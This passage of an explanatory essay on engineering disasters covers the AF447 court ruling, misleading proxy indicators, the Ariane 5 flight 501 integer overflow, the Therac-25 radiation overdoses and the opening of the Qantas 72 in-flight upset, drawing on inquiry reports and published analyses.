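- It did not provide a message that explained the cause of the failure within the first few seconds, although incidents involving all three probes had shown the need for one.
- It did not introduce a new stall recovery procedure before the accident.
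- It classed the probe failure as "major" when it should have been "hazardous". The court thought that the higher class would have led to compulsory corrective action and allowed the aircraft to be grounded.
- It delayed informing airlines about the danger.

The court found that Air France had not properly trained its pilots to handle frozen probes and had made poor use of reports from its crews, who had repeatedly encountered the problem in 2008 and 2009.

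The 60-knot rule is not among the faults that the court identified. This fits the timing of the flight, since those faults all concern what the pilots knew, or could have learned, before the aircraft stalled. The message about the cause would have mattered most, because it could have led the crew to the right procedure in the 46 seconds before the continuous warning began.

The court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which goes too far, because the BEA found that the aircraft would have stayed close to its altitude if the copilot had left the stick alone, and the TAM crew recovered from a similar start. The court had better grounds for rejecting the defence's argument that the pilots' mistakes broke the chain of causes, because earlier crews had also failed to use the procedure and doubted the warning. The BEA's findings on training support the court on this point,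 although Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) describes a wide gap between the court's account and the BEA's.

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier submissions. A lawyer for the families said another full trial was possible if the higher court found fault with the ruling. The court does not appear to have decided the appeals by early December 2026.

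### A proxy shown as the state itself

The instruments at Three Mile Island and on flight 447 did not directly show some of the conditions the crews needed to know. They relied on proxies, which were easier to measure and usually matched those conditions. At Three Mile Island, the current in the solenoid served as a proxy for the valve's position, and the level in the pressurizer for the water around the core. On the A330, the stall warning used measured airspeed to judge whether the angle-of-attack readings were usable. The crews interpreted each indication as if it described the valve, the core or the wing itself.

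An indicator that relies on a proxy can pass many tests. In any check with a working valve, the relief valve light would have matched the valve's position. It was wrong only when the valve stuck, which was when the operators most needed to know the position. The 60-knot rule was also correct on every ordinary taxi and landing, and it failed only in a stall so deep that no test crew would have entered it on purpose.

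The best remedy is to measure the state itself, for example with a sensor that detects whether the valve has moved. Where this is impossible, the display can at least show that a measurement is missing. The A330's stall warning could be silent because the wing was not stalled or because the computers had rejected the readings. Similarly, the absence of a disagreement alert on most 737 MAX aircraft could mean that the sensors agreed or that the alert did not work. A message that the stall warning was unavailable would have given the crew of flight 447 a reason not to treat the silence as an improvement, although it would not have taught them how to recover.

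## Ariane 5: reused software whose limits were judged irrelevant

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. Nobody was on board, and the debris fell on swamp and savanna near the launch pad at Kourou, French Guiana. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at 1.9 billion French francs (about $370 million) and a year's delay to the programme.

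People misread their instruments at Three Mile Island and on flight 447, but on Ariane 5 the main computer misinterpreted the instrument data after a number in an unneeded calculation grew too large for the memory set aside for it. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which reconstructed the sequence in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

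### A calculation that continued after lift-off

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a standby. The main computer used the active unit's data to steer the rocket by swivelling the nozzles of the main engine and the two boosters.

Before launch, each unit had to align itself, using gravity to find which way was down and the Earth's rotation to find north. This calculation assumes the rocket is standing still. In flight, its results are meaningless because it treats the rocket's movement as sensor error.

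On Ariane 4, the previous model, the units switched to flight mode nine seconds before launch, but engineers let the alignment run for another 50 seconds in case the countdown stopped in the last few seconds. This was unlikely, but a normal realignment took at least 45 minutes, long enough to miss a short launch window. The extra 50 seconds gave the ground equipment time to take back control. This feature proved useful once, in 1989.

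Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. The project kept it "for commonality reasons", which the board took to mean that people did not want to change software that worked. As a result, the alignment was due to run for roughly the first 40 seconds of flight.

### The number that did not fit

The alignment produced a value called the horizontal bias, or BH, which indicated how precise the alignment was. BH depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

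Suppose, for illustration, that BH reached 8,000 at some point in an Ariane 4 flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so if BH rose in proportion, it would reach 40,000 at the same point. The 16-bit patterns for these two numbers are:

- 8,000: 0001 1111 0100 0000, which a computer reads as 8,000
- 40,000: 1001 1100 0100 0000, which a computer reads as −25,536

The second pattern gives the wrong number because the first bit of a signed 16-bit integer stands for −32,768. On flight 501, the processor raised an exception instead of storing a wrong number. An exception is a signal that the processor could not carry out an instruction normally.

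The specification required a unit that encountered any exception to report a failure, save the details in memory and shut down its processor. The standby unit did this 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, about 30 seconds into the flight. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, because it was running the same program and sensing the same motion.

The main computer now had no working unit to switch to. The active unit had sent diagnostic data as it failed, and the main computer interpreted these as flight data showing that the rocket was pointing the wrong way. The computer therefore swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct an error that did not exist. The rocket turned until its angle of attack exceeded 20 degrees. Air loads pulled the boosters away from the main stage, which correctly triggered the self-destruct system. The alignment function would have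 switched itself off about ten seconds after the exception.

Both units were in good condition when they shut down. Four months later, the computer scientist Gérard Berry said in his talk *Logiciels* (1996) that a hundred such rockets would all have exploded at the same point. An ordinary Ariane 5 launch was enough to produce the trigger condition.

### Why the conversion had no protection

The developers analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables that could overflow in such conversions. They protected only four, because each check takes processing time and the project had set a target of using no more than 80% of the processor's capacity. They left BH and two others unprotected, reasoning that each either had a physical limit or would stay far below the maximum.

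This conclusion was correct for Ariane 4, which could not gain enough horizontal velocity in those 40 seconds to bring BH close to the limit. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, defend the decision, arguing that engineers who have proved that something cannot happen need not check for it.

That is a fair principle, but the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. No one had fully understood what values BH might take after lift-off either. The developers' conclusion was true for Ariane 4, but they had not proved it. This made it harder to reuse safely, because a proper calculation would have used the trajectory as an input, and anyone with a new trajectory would have known to repeat it.

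The source code contained no explanation of the decision. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to it, but the project had so much documentation that the assumption was, in the board's words, "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". Jézéquel and Meyer say that the 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a mission document.

Colin O'Halloran, a member of the board, later recalled that the developers had originally included a guard against the overflow but removed it to lighten the processor's load, according to Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020). The board's report mentions only that they left BH unprotected. On either account, they were saving processing time on a calculation that Ariane 5 did not need. Berry pointed out that deleting the calculation would have saved more time than leaving it unprotected.

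### How an assumption can expire

The assumption that BH would stay small depended on Ariane 4's trajectory. It stopped being true when the same software flew on the faster Ariane 5. Ariane 4's successful flights could not have revealed the problem, because none of them could produce a BH value large enough to trigger it.

The requirement behind the calculation may have been out of date even earlier. In *Ariane notes* (2005), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin explains, citing a paper by O'Halloran, that the original Ariane 4 units had mechanical gyroscopes. Engineers later rebuilt the units with laser gyroscopes and rewrote the software in Ada. The board's best guess was that the process that overflowed had made sense only for the mechanical version.

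Ladkin concludes that the project reused old requirements, not old software. This is hard to reconcile with the board's finding that Ariane 5's unit was practically the same as one then flying on Ariane 4, especially in its software. Perhaps the code came from the newer Ariane 4 unit and the requirement from the older one. O'Halloran reasonably argues in the engineers' defence that, when they wrote the requirements, they may not have been able to foresee that Ariane 5 would have no use for the quick realignment.

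Other projects have kept functions they did not need. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson describes the 1999 launch of a Milstar military satellite on a Titan rocket. The manufacturer had decided that a filter for roll measurements was unnecessary but left it in "for consistency". An engineer then entered a wrong value for the filter, the rocket lost roll control, and the satellite ended up in a useless orbit. Reused software can also depend on the original hardware, as it did when the makers of the Therac radiotherapy machines reused software from one model in the next.

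### Why no test showed the overflow

The supplier tested the inertial reference unit thoroughly for the physical conditions of flight, but never ran it through an Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification, so a supplier testing against those documents had no reason to try it. A laboratory cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration, but engineers could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it artificial accelerometer signals. The board concluded that this would have exposed the fault.

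Engineers had another chance to find the problem at a facility that simulated complete flights, including the planned trajectory, variations on it and equipment failures. Each command from the main computer changed the simulated flight, which changed the data the computer received. Much of the equipment was real, but software models replaced the two inertial reference units. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the simulations did not account for the alignment function.

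The project had originally planned to include the real units, with simulated signals in place of their sensor readings. It changed its mind in 1992, for several reasons:

- It considered the units fully qualified by their own tests.
- The electronics that generated the artificial signals were not precise enough to test the navigation software.
- Engineers could simulate a unit's failures only with a model.
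- The real units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which would have complicated the connection between them.

The board accepted that these arguments were technically valid, but thought the project should have settled for less precision to test the whole system together. The argument that the units were already qualified was the weakest, because the earlier tests had omitted the trajectory too. Each group of testers could reasonably believe that another test covered what its own left out. The project's reviewers, who dealt with thousands of other problems, also missed the gap.

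After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the trajectory data from flight 501, and it failed in the same way. A single realistic simulation of a normal flight, with the real unit connected, would have revealed the overflow to the original testers even if they had not suspected one.

### Software error or system error?

The board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the unit's software. It also criticised the programme for preparing for random hardware failures, which a backup unit can handle, but not for design errors that both units share. The board wanted software to be assumed faulty until shown to be correct, the reverse of the programme's practice.

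Le Lann, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, objected that the programmers had made no error. The space BH needed depended on how fast the rocket would fly, which the rocket's engineers were responsible for working out. If a chip with the same 16-bit limit had done the conversion, the flight would have failed in the same way, and he thought calling that failure a hardware error would be as meaningless as calling the actual one a software error. He blamed system engineering, the work of turning the needs of a whole rocket into complete specifications for its parts. In *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, he added that only an Ariane 5 engineer could have known that the alignment was useless after lift-off.

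He wanted engineers to prove that a design meets its requirements before anyone builds it, using methods like those his own group was developing. The supplier had followed its specification, including the instruction to shut down after any exception, which supports his view of where the fault lay. But his disagreement with the board is partly about terminology, because the board also criticised the missing trajectory and the system tests. The developers' software analysis had also identified BH as a variable that might overflow, but nobody had determined whether it could do so on Ariane 5.

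As a remedy, Jézéquel and Meyer proposed "design by contract", in which programmers state in the code the conditions each reusable piece of software needs to work. The conversion would have carried a statement that BH must not exceed a given maximum, and reviewers would have checked that Ariane 5 met this condition. Jézéquel and Meyer thought this would probably have prevented the accident. Meyer worked for EiffelSoft, whose programming language, Eiffel, has such contracts built in.

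Ken Garlington, who had experience of safety-critical software, disputed this in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). He argued that the developers, who thought an overflow improbable, might have omitted the condition or written it wrongly. Even Jézéquel and Meyer's example set no lower limit, although a large negative number would also overflow. An earlier draft by Garlington added that the reviewers would have needed to understand the whole rocket, read the code as well as the other documents, pick this condition out of many, and have Ariane 5's trajectory to compare it with.

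Automatic checks would also have missed the problem in any test that used Ariane 4's trajectory, because the condition would have held. Jézéquel and Meyer conceded that the project would probably have turned the checks off in flight to save processing time. Leaving them on would not have been enough, because a violated condition also raises an exception, and any exception shut the unit down.

Garlington was right that a contract alone would probably not have saved flight 501, but it would have made the limit easier to find for anyone who had the trajectory. The unit's developers knew that BH had to fit into 16 bits, and the rocket's designers knew how fast it would fly, but nobody had put the two facts together and seen the danger. Jézéquel and Meyer offered a good way to record the limit, but their proposal did not ensure that the person who read it would also have the trajectory.

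### The board's recommendations

The board made 14 recommendations. It wanted the alignment switched off immediately after lift-off and, more generally, no software function running in flight unless the rocket needed it. It also wanted specifications and test requirements to include the trajectory. Reviewers should look for unstated assumptions in all the flight software, check the range of every variable and explicitly state any restrictions on the use of equipment. The documents that justified design decisions should receive as much attention as the code, and people from outside the project should judge whether the arguments in them were sound.

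Two of the recommendations would also help against faults that no reviewer had found. They were to simulate complete flights before every mission, with as much real equipment as possible, and to have sensors never stop sending their best estimates. On flight 501 the overflowing value served no purpose, so a unit that ignored the error could probably have kept measuring the rocket's attitude correctly. But a unit with a real fault may keep sending wrong data, and the main computer then needs some way to recognise it.

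ESA said it would act on all the recommendations. Its measures included switching off the alignment after lift-off, stopping the processor from shutting down automatically when it detected a fault, and testing the unit's electronics with real trajectories. The next two Ariane 5 launches, 502 and 503, flew with the alignment switched off after lift-off.

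## Therac-25: software faults that earlier hardware had kept harmless

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses of radiation to six patients in the United States and Canada. Only eleven of the machines were in use. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, because there was no official inquiry.

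Like Ariane 5, the Therac-25 reused software from earlier models. Ariane's reused code had worked safely on the older rocket, but some of the Therac code was already faulty on the older machine, whose hardware had kept the faults from hurting anyone.

### Two treatments from one beam

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow beam and had two treatment modes. In electron mode, used for tumours near the surface, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, used for deeper tumours, the electrons struck a target and produced X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter then evened out. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much electron current as electron mode (Leveson, 1995, *Medical Devices*).

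A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In its third position, called field light, a mirror reflected ordinary light to show the operator where the beam would strike the patient. The beam was never supposed to come on in that position.

The Therac-25 was deadly when it ran at X-ray current without the target and filter in place. The electrons then reached the patient directly, at about 100 times the normal current. If the magnets were not spreading the beam either, it struck an area about a centimetre across.

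Machines of this kind traditionally had interlocks, electrical or mechanical devices that keep the beam off unless the equipment is in the right place. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of them with software checks.

### The six overdoses

A single treatment typically delivers about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill. The overdoses hit only small parts of the body, but most were many times larger. The dose estimates are rough because clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different doses.

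| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | The patient lost a breast and the use of one arm. |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | The patient died of cancer in November. The overdose had ruined her hip. |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | The patient needed surgery and has scars and a minor disability. |
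| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | The patient died of the overdose five months later. |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | The patient died of the overdose on 1 May. |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | The patient, who had terminal cancer, died in April of complications from the overdose. |

Investigators traced the Tyler overdoses to one software fault and the second Yakima overdose to another. Nobody could establish what caused the first three overdoses, although an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the one at Hamilton probably had the same cause as the second at Yakima.

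### How a physicist and an operator reproduced the overdose

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler prepared a man for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to the upper back. Most of her patients received X-rays, so she typed "x" out of habit. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" and pressed the return key several times to get back to the bottom of the screen. When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed 6 units of radiation delivered out of the 202 she had requested, so she pressed "P" to proceed, as operators normally did after a minor stoppage.

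The patient was alone in a shielded room where the intercom was broken and the video link was unplugged. The first beam felt like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the operator pressed "P", and he felt a second shock in his arm. A doctor suspected only an electric shock, and the hospital used the machine for the rest of the day.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without producing Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly told the hospital that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The engineers suggested an electrical problem, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital resumed treatments on 7 April.

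Four days later the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face. Malfunction 54 appeared again, and she heard him moaning over the repaired intercom.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service immediately. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and after much effort the two of them made the message appear again. They found that the fault depended on how fast they typed the correction. According to Leveson and Turner, Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. His first measurement of the dose was 804 rads, but the radiation had exceeded what his instrument could measure. After adjusting his equipment, he put the dose at more than 4,000 rads.

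The next day an AECL engineer called to say he could not reproduce the error. Hager told him how quickly to type, and AECL then reproduced it on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads.

Saturation also explained the low reading on the operator's screen. The beam was too concentrated for the machine's own radiation detectors to measure, so they registered a small dose when the patient had received an enormous one. The false reading encouraged the operator to make things worse, as the water-level reading had at Three Mile Island.

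### The edit that the program missed

The Therac-25's program ran several tasks at once. They exchanged information through shared variables, which are places in memory that more than one task can read and change. Leveson and Turner found no other real coordination between the tasks. This made race conditions possible, which are faults where the result depends on the order or timing of tasks that use the same data. For example, one task may read a value and begin to act on it just before another task changes it. The same keystrokes can then produce a correct result or a dangerous one, depending on when the operator makes them.

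AECL described the Tyler fault to the FDA, and Leveson and Turner reconstructed it from that description, which left some questions open. It worked roughly like this:

1. The operator entered X-ray mode. The keyboard task stored the choice in a two-byte variable. One byte determined the position of the turntable, and the data-entry routine used the other to choose the beam settings.
2. The cursor reached the bottom line of the screen, and the keyboard task marked data entry as complete.
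3. The data-entry routine loaded the X-ray settings and called another routine to set the machine's bending magnets. There were several magnets, and setting them all took about eight seconds.
4. A timing routine ran once for each magnet. It looked for changes to the prescription, but only while a certain flag (a marker in memory) was on. The timing routine switched this flag off at the end of its first run, so it ignored any changes made while the remaining magnets were being set.
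5. During those seconds the operator moved the cursor up, changed the mode to electrons and returned to the bottom line. The keyboard task stored the new mode, and a separate task moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The data-entry routine resumed without detecting the change. It found data entry marked as complete, and the program moved on with the X-ray settings still in place.

The screen now showed an electron treatment, and the turntable had no target in the beam's path, but the current was at the X-ray level. The software apparently did not check for this mismatch.

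AECL corrected the flag so that it stayed on until all the magnets were set. It also had to fix a weakness in the "complete" marker, which showed only that the cursor had reached the bottom line at some point. The program could therefore leave data entry while the operator was still editing.

Operators had complained that entering a treatment took too long, so before installing the first machine AECL let them copy existing values by pressing the return key, which made fast corrections easier.

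### The counter that returned to zero

The second Yakima accident began when the operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. He then used the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable into position for treatment.

While the machine prepared for treatment, a setup routine ran several hundred times. On each pass it added 1 to a variable called Class3. Another task checked the turntable's position unless Class3 was zero.

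Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 gives 256, which needs a ninth bit:

1111 1111 + 1 = 1 0000 0000

The byte kept only the last eight bits, which were all zeros on every 256th pass, so on those passes the program skipped its check of the turntable. According to Leveson and Turner, the operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, with the turntable still in the field-light position. The beam came on at full energy with no target and no magnets to spread it, struck the mirror and scattered onto the patient, who had been due to receive 86 rads in total.

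The processor on Ariane 5 detected the overflow, but the Therac-25 kept running with the wrong number. AECL repaired the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding to it.

The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, even though the fault could occur on one pass in every 256. Either the dangerous moment was much shorter than a full pass, or few treatments used the command in this way.

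### Why careful testing missed both faults

One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years and left little documentation. AECL tested a small part of the software on a simulator but did most of its testing by running the whole machine. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

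More testing of the same kind would not have helped much. To trigger the Tyler fault, someone had to enter the wrong mode, reach the bottom of the screen, go back, correct the mode and return, all within about eight seconds. A tester who typed correct prescriptions would never do this, however fast he typed, and one who made the mistake deliberately but checked each field before moving on would take too long. AECL's engineers twice failed to reproduce the fault, even though it had just injured patients.

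Long practice had made the operator fast enough to trigger the fault. Her mistake, typing "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, was common because most of her patients received X-ray treatment.

Leveson and Turner report that Edward Miller, the FDA official who had linked the Hamilton and Yakima accidents, thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depended on an operator acting within a very short interval. He concluded that designers had to prevent such errors from causing a catastrophe. Leveson's *Medical Devices* calls the software untestable, because standard methods would probably have missed the known faults. That is a criticism of the needlessly complicated design and doesn't excuse AECL's thin testing. AECL did find the counter problem by reading the code, within days of the second Yakima accident, although by then it had a good idea of what to look for.

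AECL may also have had an early warning. Its quality control manager testified that staff had found a "cursor up" problem at the Marietta clinic and one other clinic in early 1985, and again that summer. Both times they thought they had fixed it. Leveson and Turner could not determine whether the problem was related to the Tyler fault.

### The fuses on the Therac-20

AECL had developed an earlier machine, the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy centre, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. At first he could not reproduce it, but he had noticed that whenever a new class of students started using the machine, its fuses and circuit breakers tripped and shut it down. These shutdowns might happen three times a week and then stop for months.

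New students made many different mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger experimented and found that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. These edits triggered the same fault that had killed the patients in Tyler, where an expert operator had triggered it by working quickly.

Nobody had come to harm on the Therac-20 because independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on when the software set up a dangerous treatment. This is called masking. One part of a system prevents the harm that another part would do, so the fault stays unseen until someone removes the protecting part. AECL removed this protection when it chose not to duplicate all the old hardware protections on the Therac-25.

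The hardware kept patients safe by masking the software faults, but this also made the faults harder to recognize. Each blown fuse was a sign that something was wrong with the software, but it looked like a nuisance to the people running the machine. Years without an injury showed only that the software was safe in combination with the protective circuits. AECL was unlikely to notice this limitation, because its quality assurance manager apparently did not know until Borger's discovery that the Therac-25 used any Therac-20 routines.

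### What the safety assessment left out

AECL's safety assessment of March 1983 used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a hazard to the events that could cause it. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They counted computer errors only when faulty hardware or random disturbances caused them.

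The fault tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ (one in 100 billion) and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ (one in 250 million). The assessment did not justify either figure. Perhaps they were reasonable for the random hardware errors they covered, but the labels suggested that they covered every cause. Twice in three weeks at Tyler, the machine combined the settings for one mode with the turntable position for the other.

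AECL produced another doubtful figure after the Hamilton accident. It could not reproduce the failure, but it suspected one of the switches that sensed the turntable's position. It modified the switches and the software that read them, and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet AECL admitted in its final report to the FDA that it could only suspect the cause. Leveson and Turner guess that AECL had multiplied the probability of a switch failing by the probabilities of other protections failing, a calculation that is irrelevant if the software was at fault.

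These figures affected what hospitals believed. When the first Yakima patient developed striped burns, the staff considered her chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the pattern. They also asked AECL, which replied in February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor an operator could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose because of the new safety devices and the claimed improvement. AECL had already told the physicist at Marietta that the beam could not reach a patient without being properly spread. According to Hager, AECL told him a month after its letter to Yakima that it knew of no overdoses. It had already investigated the one at Hamilton.

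The hospitals could have coped better with silence. AECL's assurances gave them a reason to stop looking.

### Error codes that explained nothing

Many of the machine's error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention the codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explaining them. A sheet attached to the machine described Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been too high or too low. *Medical Devices* adds that AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development.

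Operators saw so many stoppages that they no longer worried about them. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 on some days, all supposedly involving underdoses. One operator testified that her instructors had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

Leveson and Turner regard the user interface as a side issue. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account of an accident that killed two patients, gives it more weight, listing the poor interface, the obscure message and the machine's failure to shut down permanently alongside the software faults. Both views have some merit. The first beam at Tyler delivered its dose in less than a second, too quickly for any message to help. But a warning that the dose might have been far too high would have given the operator a reason not to press "P". It might also have saved the second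 patient, because the hospital would have had more reason to keep the machine out of service.

### Fixing one fault at a time

On 15 April 1986, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The letter did not describe the defect or the danger. The FDA objected and made AECL write again. Similarly, Boeing's first bulletin after the Lion Air crash did not mention MCAS.

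AECL and the FDA were still negotiating the permanent repairs when the second Yakima accident revealed an unrelated fault. By February 1987 the FDA knew of at least two more. Some keys normally used to edit the prescription could start the beam, and the program could replace a very low dose with a stored value without informing the operator. An FDA director wrote that he was not convinced there were no other faults. The American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatments, and this advice lasted until August.

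Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing individual faults did not make the machine safe, because there is "always another software bug". They wanted protection that did not depend on the software. The final repairs included a circuit that measured each pulse of radiation and cut off the beam after one excessive pulse. The original software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The repairs also added interlocks and an independent sensor for the turntable.

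The history of that sensor strongly supports their argument. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended one in September 1985, and the Canadian regulator asked for it in November, but AECL did not install it. The sensor would probably have prevented the second Yakima overdose, even though nobody yet knew about the counter, because the turntable was in a position where the beam should never have come on. It would have been less useful at Tyler, where the turntable was in a permitted position but the beam settings were wrong.

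But independent protection can also let a fault remain in the software, as on the Therac-20, because the hardware keeps blocking its effects. Every interlock trip should therefore prompt an investigation. Leveson and Turner wanted manufacturers to record what their machines did and follow up any hint of a problem.

### Leveson's view thirty years later

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that little had changed. Engineers were still replacing hardware protections with software or putting those protections under software control. Many still assumed that software with a good record in one system would be safe in another. Radiation overdoses had continued, and she thought regulation of medical software had become weak after the FDA's impressive early response. Automatic records were now common, but they contained so much data that people often noticed signs of trouble only after an accident.

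She also argued that almost all software-related accidents came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. If so, the Therac-25 accidents were unusual, while those involving MCAS and Ariane 5 were typical.

She criticised calculated probabilities most harshly. She wrote that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over three decades, such figures had helped convince decision-makers that the accident could not happen. However, a sample made up only of accidents cannot show how often the figures were right. As an alternative, she offered the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and excludes predicted probabilities. The programme had not lost a submarine in 54 years, whereas the navy had previously lost one every three years on average. That record does not show how much of the improvement came from excluding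 probabilities.

Her better argument was that engineers can't calculate how likely a specific software fault is to cause an accident without knowing enough about it to fix it. AECL could have estimated the real chance of a wrong mode only if someone had known about the eight-second edit, and that person could have corrected the flag.

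## Qantas 72: a flaw nobody had found in 28 million flight hours

Airbus developed the A330's flight control software far more carefully than AECL had developed the Therac-25's, with reviews, simulations and tests at every stage, but it still contained a dangerous flaw. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft took about two seconds to respond. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less sharply.

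According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. Nobody died, and the crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

The flight control computers had commanded both dives because they calculated that the angle of attack was far too high. One instrument had sent them false readings, and the filter that should have blocked these had let some through. Before the accident, this flaw in the filter was unknown to Airbus, the instrument's maker Northrop Grumman, the certifiers, Qantas and its pilots.

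### How the computers checked the angle of attack

The A330 had three air data inertial reference units. Each combined an inertial reference unit with electronics that processed airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. The flight control computers compared the three angle-of-attack readings 25 times a second.

For most measurements the computers used the median of the three values, so one wild reading had no effect. This worked less well for the angle of attack, because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with three safeguards:

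- The computers limited how fast the value they used could change.
- If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds and ignored the current readings.
- If any reading stayed too far from the median for more than one second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

The filter could handle a reading that jumped and stayed wrong, one that drifted, or a single spike. But when the 1.2-second hold ended, the computers accepted the average of the current readings from sensors 1 and 2 without checking it against sensor 3 or limiting the jump. This was safe if the spike had ended by then or the one-second rule had already removed the faulty unit, but not if the first spike had ended and a second had begun.

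### The two spikes

The flight recorder stored the angle of attack only once a second, so Airbus used simulations to work out what had happened in between. The times below run from the start of the first spike. Sensor 2 read about 2.3 degrees throughout.

| Time (seconds) | Sensor 1 | Value the computers used | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 0 | 2.3° | 2.3° | The readings agree. |
| 0 | 50.6° | 2.3° | The first spike starts the 1.2-second hold. |
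| Before 1.0 | 2.3° | 2.3° | The spike ends too soon for the computers to reject the unit. |
| 1.2 | 50.6° | 26° | The hold ends during a second spike, and the computers command nose-down. |
| About 1.6 | 2.3° | Falling from 26° | The second spike ends. |
| About 3.0 | 2.3° | Below the trigger level | The nose-down command ends. |

The 26 degrees was the average of a false reading of 50.6 and a true one of 2.3. Two protective functions responded. Stall protection moved the elevators by 4 degrees, and a function that countered a tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6. The limit on sudden changes then made things worse by letting the false value fall only gradually after the spike ended.

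The computers' fault checks limited the harm. Each computer calculated its commands in two separate channels, which sampled the readings at slightly different moments and so produced different elevator commands. These mismatches took computers out of their normal roles one after another. During the second dive, the system switched to a mode without the stall protection. The ATSB expected this change to prevent further dives as severe as the first.

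### Wrong data marked as valid

The false readings came from unit 1, which began to malfunction two minutes before the first dive. It sent each measurement as a 32-bit string that included a label identifying the measurement, the value, and a marker showing whether the value was valid. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another.

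Altitude may have been the source of the 50.6 degrees. The same bit that stood for 32,768 feet in an altitude message stood for 45 degrees in an angle-of-attack message, and each bit below it was worth half as much as the one before. The two largest parts of 37,000 feet in binary are 32,768 and 4,096. Read as an angle, those two bits give:

45 + 5.625 = 50.625 degrees

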